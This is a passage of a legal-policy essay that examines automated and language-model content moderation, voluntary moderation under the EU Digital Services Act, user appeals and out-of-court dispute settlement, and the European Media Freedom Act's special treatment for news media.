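Removing less content does not always leave people freer to speak. Kuczerawy and her co-authors accept that hate speech can drive people out of public debate, especially those from marginalised communities. The doctrine of positive obligations, which Kuczerawy relies on, could therefore also support measures against hate speech.

There is evidence that platforms leave too much hateful and terrorist content online. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that decides disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that people had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. Users chose which decisions to dispute, so the figure does not describe moderation in general. FRA found hatred of women very easy to locate with a keyword search, and several of its interviewees thought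 platforms neglect right-wing terrorist content.

Changing the score at which a tool acts only trades wrongful removals for missed violations, or the reverse. It does not help when the tool works worse for one group than for another. In May 2021, Meta removed too much content in Arabic and relatively little in Hebrew, and changing a single threshold could not have corrected both.

Human moderators make mistakes too, so a tool's error rate should be compared with theirs. FRA's interviewees said outsourced moderators may have 10 to 20 seconds for each item and a strict limit on how many cases they can refer to specialists. Under those conditions, removing an item is often safer for the moderator. Kuczerawy's 2018 paper cites a case in which a manual review confirmed an algorithm's disputed decision.

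Companies that build or use these tools tend to want both human and automated moderation. KU Leuven and the University of Amsterdam held a workshop in February 2023 with participants from nine organisations, including an Austrian newspaper and an American owner of very large platforms. Schjøtt Hansen, Krack, Dutkiewicz and Kuczerawy (2023), in *AI4Media Results in Brief*, report that the participants considered AI necessary for moderation at scale, partly because it spares moderators some of the most disturbing material. The participants also considered human oversight necessary for borderline cases such as satire. These are the views of a small group, not Kuczerawy's own conclusions.

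The workshop also showed that replacing software with people would not remove the problem, because moderators apply rules inconsistently and developers then train models on their decisions. The gap between languages may be easier to narrow, because two participants had adapted models to related languages with high accuracy using only 10–20% labelled data.

### Moderation by large language models

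Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, weaken the objection about context because a platform can give them the post, the surrounding conversation and the rule itself. In a report published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak suggests that their main advantage over older tools may be that they handle context better. One study Wisniak cites found that, when given the context, models such as GPT-4o could decode up to 98.5% of words altered to evade moderation, such as "unalive" for "suicide".

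A system tested in another study from 2024 did worse, correctly passing 92.3% of the posts that followed the rules but catching only 43.1% of those that broke them. At those rates, it would flag 4,310 illegal posts and about 769,000 lawful ones in the example of 10 million posts, so only one flag in 180 would be right. This comparison is harsh on the system, because posts that break a platform's rules are usually much more common than illegal ones. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so neither study is a good guide to what a current model can do.

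Wisniak expects language models to moderate poorly during wars and other crises, which produce new slurs and references that are rare in the training data. A platform can reduce this problem by giving the model current information along with the post, and Wisniak describes a system that retrieves evidence in real time to correct misinformation. A harder problem arises if many platforms build on the same few models. They may then make the same mistakes, so moving a wrongly removed post to another platform would help less.

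Language models also cannot supply facts they have not been given. Even a model that interprets the restaurant review correctly cannot determine from the text whether there were mice in the kitchen. Kuczerawy's objection has therefore weakened since 2018 for posts that are hard to judge because of irony, quotation or dialect, but much less for posts whose legality depends on outside facts. Language models do not make vague definitions precise either, although a model may apply one reading more consistently than a team of moderators would.

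## Voluntary moderation, transparency and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The ban on general monitoring does not stop a host from voluntarily searching its users' posts. But a search can give the host knowledge of illegal content, and the host then risks losing the liability exemption.

### Why the EU rule is not a "Good Samaritan" rule

The United States removed most of this risk in 1996. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court had held an online service liable for defamatory posts because it tried to remove objectionable content and did not catch all of it. A service could therefore be safer not moderating at all. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith and services that miss unlawful material, with exceptions such as federal crimes. Lawyers call this "Good Samaritan" protection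 because it keeps a service from being worse off for trying to help.

In 2017 the European Commission adopted the "Good Samaritan" name and assured hosts that they would not automatically lose the liability exemption by searching voluntarily, since they could still remove whatever they found. In *The EU Commission on Voluntary Monitoring*, a 2018 blog post, Kuczerawy called this "Good Samaritan 0.5" because it protects a host that finds illegal content and removes it, but not one that searches and misses something. She added that searching more increases this risk, because the host has more chances to overlook illegal content.

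In its draft DSA of December 2020, the Commission turned its assurance into a rule, Article 6. Kuczerawy tested the rule with an example in *The Good Samaritan that wasn’t* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). A moderator trained to recognise incitement to violence watches a video, finds none and leaves it up, without noticing that the video defames someone. A court could hold that the host knew, or should have known, about the defamation. If nobody had watched the video, the host would probably have kept its exemption until someone complained. Kuczerawy expected cautious hosts to respond by removing more than they needed to.

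Defamation is not the best example here, because a moderator usually can't tell from a video whether an accusation is false, so a court might well find that the illegality was not apparent. The risk is greater when a moderator looking for one offence overlooks another that is obvious from the video, such as an explicit threat.

The rule is now Article 7 of the DSA, which *EU Digital Law. Art 7 DSA Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance* (2025) reproduces. Like the draft, it provides that hosts do not lose their liability exemption "solely because" they investigate voluntarily. The draft mentioned good faith and diligence only in a recital, but the final article makes them conditions of the protection. Under recital 26, diligence includes safeguards against removing lawful content and reasonable steps to make automated tools reliable. This partly answers Kuczerawy's worry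 about excessive removal, because a host can't show diligence by deleting everything doubtful.

However, the final text still has the gap she found. Searching for illegal content does not by itself count against a host, but any knowledge the host gains from the search still does. Article 7 does not specify what happens to a host that searched diligently and missed something, so her comparison with Section 230 still holds.

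### From the terms and conditions to the courts

The DSA gives users several safeguards against wrongful removal, whether or not the host searched voluntarily. Suppose the review site from the earlier example is too large for the DSA's small-company exemptions and deletes the review about mice in the restaurant kitchen.

Under Article 14, the site's terms and conditions must already have described its moderation tools in clear language, including any use of algorithms and human review. The site must also apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights. *Artificial Intelligence and Media* notes that the courts will have to work out what "due regard" means.

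Article 17 entitles the reviewer to a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must give the legal or contractual ground for the deletion, disclose whether software detected the review or made the decision, and explain how to challenge it. Platforms also send these statements to the Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. The reviewer needs this information to know what to argue, but it may be wrong. As the previous section described, several platforms did not identify fully automated decisions as such in their database entries.

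She then has at least six months from the decision to complain to the site under Article 20. (The Cambridge chapter cites Article 21 for this procedure, but that article covers the next step.) The site may not decide her complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the site had kept the review, the restaurant owner could have complained instead. The Commission's draft gave no appeal to people whose reports a platform rejected, and Kuczerawy welcomed the addition of one in *Remedying Overremoval* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

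If the complaint fails or the reviewer prefers to skip it, she can choose a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21. This costs her little or nothing because the platform pays most of the expense. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform. The Commission had proposed binding decisions, but critics objected that these would create courts outside the judicial system and force platforms to carry content. Kuczerawy asked what would happen if a platform took part in the procedure and then ignored the result. She thought regulators would notice if it did so systematically.

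The reviewer may also go to court at any stage, and the outcome depends heavily on the country. Kuczerawy and Quintais (2025) compare several national cases in *‘Must-carry’, special treatment and freedom of expression on online platforms*. An Amsterdam court refused to make YouTube restore a politician's speech against pandemic measures. It relied on *Appleby*, the shopping centre case, and noted that the speech could appear elsewhere. An Italian court rejected Facebook's reasons for closing the page of the far-right movement CasaPound, partly because of Facebook's importance in political debate.

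Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook may enforce its own rules, even against lawful posts, but must inform users when it removes something and warn them before it blocks an account. It must also give reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. These requirements resemble the procedural safeguards Kuczerawy has asked legislatures to adopt.

### Delay and the standard of review

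Kuczerawy warned in 2018 that courts can take years to reverse a removal order. She cited the case of a user whose account Facebook deleted in 2011 after the user posted a picture of Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866), which shows a woman's genitals. A French court dismissed the case in 2018.

The case shows how slow litigation can be, but it did not concern a removal order from an authority, and the user lost. Courts can act faster through interim orders. SIN, a Polish organisation that teaches safer drug use, sued Meta in 2019 for removing its pages. That year, as Kuczerawy and Quintais describe, a Warsaw court temporarily barred Meta from removing SIN's pages. The first judgment came only in 2024. A user with a lawyer may therefore get temporary protection within months, but few people will hire one over a single post.

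Settlement bodies are much faster than a full trial. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A Czech photographer appealed to it in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A three-month wait may be acceptable for a photograph but is too long for a post about next week's election.

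Faster procedures would do less to address Kuczerawy's other criticism from 2018. The draft TCO Regulation required human oversight of automated removals and a complaint procedure, but she argued that neither would help much if the reviewer judged the post by the platform's terms and conditions instead of the law. She also thought that platforms have little reason to reverse their mistakes and are often reluctant to admit them.

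Much of this problem remains under the DSA. Suppose the review site's terms forbid "unproven accusations against businesses". An employee reads the reviewer's complaint carefully, sees that she has no proof of the mice, and rejects it. The review is true and lawful, but the complaint fails because Article 20 requires the site to restore only content that is neither illegal nor contrary to its terms. The reviewer could argue that the site applied the rule without due regard to her freedom of expression, but she can't know whether that argument would succeed until courts define "due regard".

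An independent reviewer may apply the same standard. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies, "with reference to human rights", and does not accept disputes about illegal content. Its review can correct a platform that misapplies its rules, but it helps much less when a user thinks the rules themselves are too strict.

How much this matters for Kuczerawy's wider argument depends on why the platform wrote the rule. If the platform simply doesn't want arguments about restaurants, the deletion is the kind of private choice she accepts. If it wrote the rule to avoid lawsuits, legal pressure still contributed to the deletion, even though the statement of reasons cites only the terms. Platforms base 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation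 decisions* (2026), and those decisions include both kinds of deletion.

### The 2022 predictions

In 2022 Kuczerawy expected a large number of appeals and more reinstated content. She also wondered whether settlement bodies would favour users, who choose them, over platforms, which pay. She thought platforms would probably respond by making their terms more precise and more restrictive.

She was right about the number of appeals. In about two years, users made the 165 million internal appeals mentioned earlier, and almost 50 million of them led to reversals. Some of these reversals concerned accounts or reduced visibility rather than removed posts. Some platforms already had appeal systems before the DSA, so not all of the reversals are due to the law. Still, this many corrections are hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms almost never admit a mistake.

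Far fewer users take their disputes to an out-of-court settlement body. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one for every 3,400 internal appeals in an average year. The comparison is rough because the Centre is only one of several such bodies and covers six platforms. It had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

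It is harder to judge whether settlement bodies favour users. The Centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than three-quarters of its decisions as overturning the platform's. But in many of these cases the Centre had decided for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. In the following year, defaults made up 72% of more than 10,200 decisions. Default decisions show that platforms failed to cooperate, but they are not evidence of bad moderation. The table covers only the cases in which the Centre reviewed the content.

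| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These rates do not suggest that the Centre automatically sides with users. It supported the platform in about two-thirds of the account disputes and in 69% of disputes about misinformation left online. A high rate could also mean that users mainly bring strong cases. The Centre's initial funding might suggest a bias towards platforms, since it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute settlements*.

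In cases where it reviewed the content, the Centre has so far agreed with users about 1,350 times that something should be taken down, and only about 300 times that a post should be put back. Civil society groups that report hate speech in bulk account for much of the difference. The result is surprising because Kuczerawy had worried that settlement bodies would order platforms to restore large amounts of "awful but lawful" content, and had discussed dispute settlement mainly as a protection against excessive removal.

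Her doubts about non-binding decisions were well founded. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from three civil society organisations over content that platforms had left online. It knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. The Centre has no consistent data on compliance in general. Platforms also cooperate poorly before a decision, particularly on suspended accounts. They supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions.

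Platforms have explained some of these refusals. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube said in 2025 it could not share users' data with the Centre because the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, though it still says that comments fall outside the DSA. The Commission has also started to pressure platforms. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings on reporting and appeal systems, which could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

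The evidence that platforms have made their terms stricter is weak. The Commission's figures measure how often platforms rely on their terms, but not whether those terms have become more restrictive since 2022. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. Political pressure and commercial interest can evidently outweigh any incentive the DSA creates to prohibit more kinds of content.

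### Special protection for the media

All of the DSA's individual remedies come after the platform has acted, but news organisations wanted a chance to object beforehand. During the negotiations, a committee of the European Parliament proposed banning very large platforms from removing or restricting content from recognised media. Another proposal, known as the "Trump amendment", would have required judicial approval before a platform suspended a politician's account. Neither proposal became law.

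The idea returned in the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), whose rules on platforms have applied since August 2025. Under Article 18, a media organisation can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised editorial standards under some form of oversight, and does not publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the organisation reasons before removing or restricting its content for breaking the platform's terms. The organisation then has 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, while the content stays up. The platform must also give priority to the organisation's later complaints. The protection does not apply when the platform acts against illegal content, protects minors or reduces the systemic risks covered by the DSA.

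Commentators often call such rules "must-carry" duties, after the laws that made cable companies transmit certain television channels. Kuczerawy and Quintais prefer "special treatment", because Article 18 delays moderation without forbidding it. After hearing the newspaper's reply, a platform may still delete the article.

The argument for this privilege is that the media inform the public and already follow editorial rules. A moderator with a few seconds can't repeat the checks a newspaper has made on a story. Prior notice also addresses Kuczerawy's complaint about late remedies, since a news report loses much of its value in a day. In *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026), the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, complained that platforms were still falling short of these duties after six months.

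Kuczerawy and Quintais accept the aim but object that recognised media already have other ways to reach an audience, while ordinary users and dissidents, who often have fewer, get no extra protection. They add that small local outlets may struggle to qualify or to enforce their rights. The final definition covers freelancers, but only as professionals, so the Syrian activists whose war crimes videos YouTube removed would probably have gained nothing from it.

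Another objection is that the privilege may protect propaganda. Kuczerawy and Quintais point to public media in Hungary and, until recently, Poland as outlets that spread disinformation and might still qualify. Article 18 leaves the initial decision on whether an outlet is really independent to the platform, which gives it power over the press. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) limit that power somewhat. A platform should not reject a declaration because it dislikes the outlet's content, and it should consult the competent regulator or self-regulatory body if fact-checkers or other civil society groups raise doubts. The exception for systemic risks also lets platforms act against some disinformation from recognised media, but a broad reading of it would leave little of the privilege.

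Kuczerawy and Quintais reject special treatment for politicians, since human rights law already protects political speech strongly and politicians rarely lack an audience. They find the media privilege easier to defend, but only as a short-term measure. It may make news organisations more dependent on platforms, which would still control how many people see their work. They prefer public funding for independent journalism and more user control over what appears in their feeds. These measures could strengthen the press, but they would not restore a post that a platform had wrongly deleted.

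The objection about equality could also support wider protection instead of none. The 2021 German judgment already requires Facebook to warn any user before it blocks their account. Extending the same right to every post would be much harder, because a 24-hour delay would also keep scams and threats online. But a suspension silences a user completely, and suspensions are the decisions for which platforms most often gave Appeals Centre Europe nothing to review.
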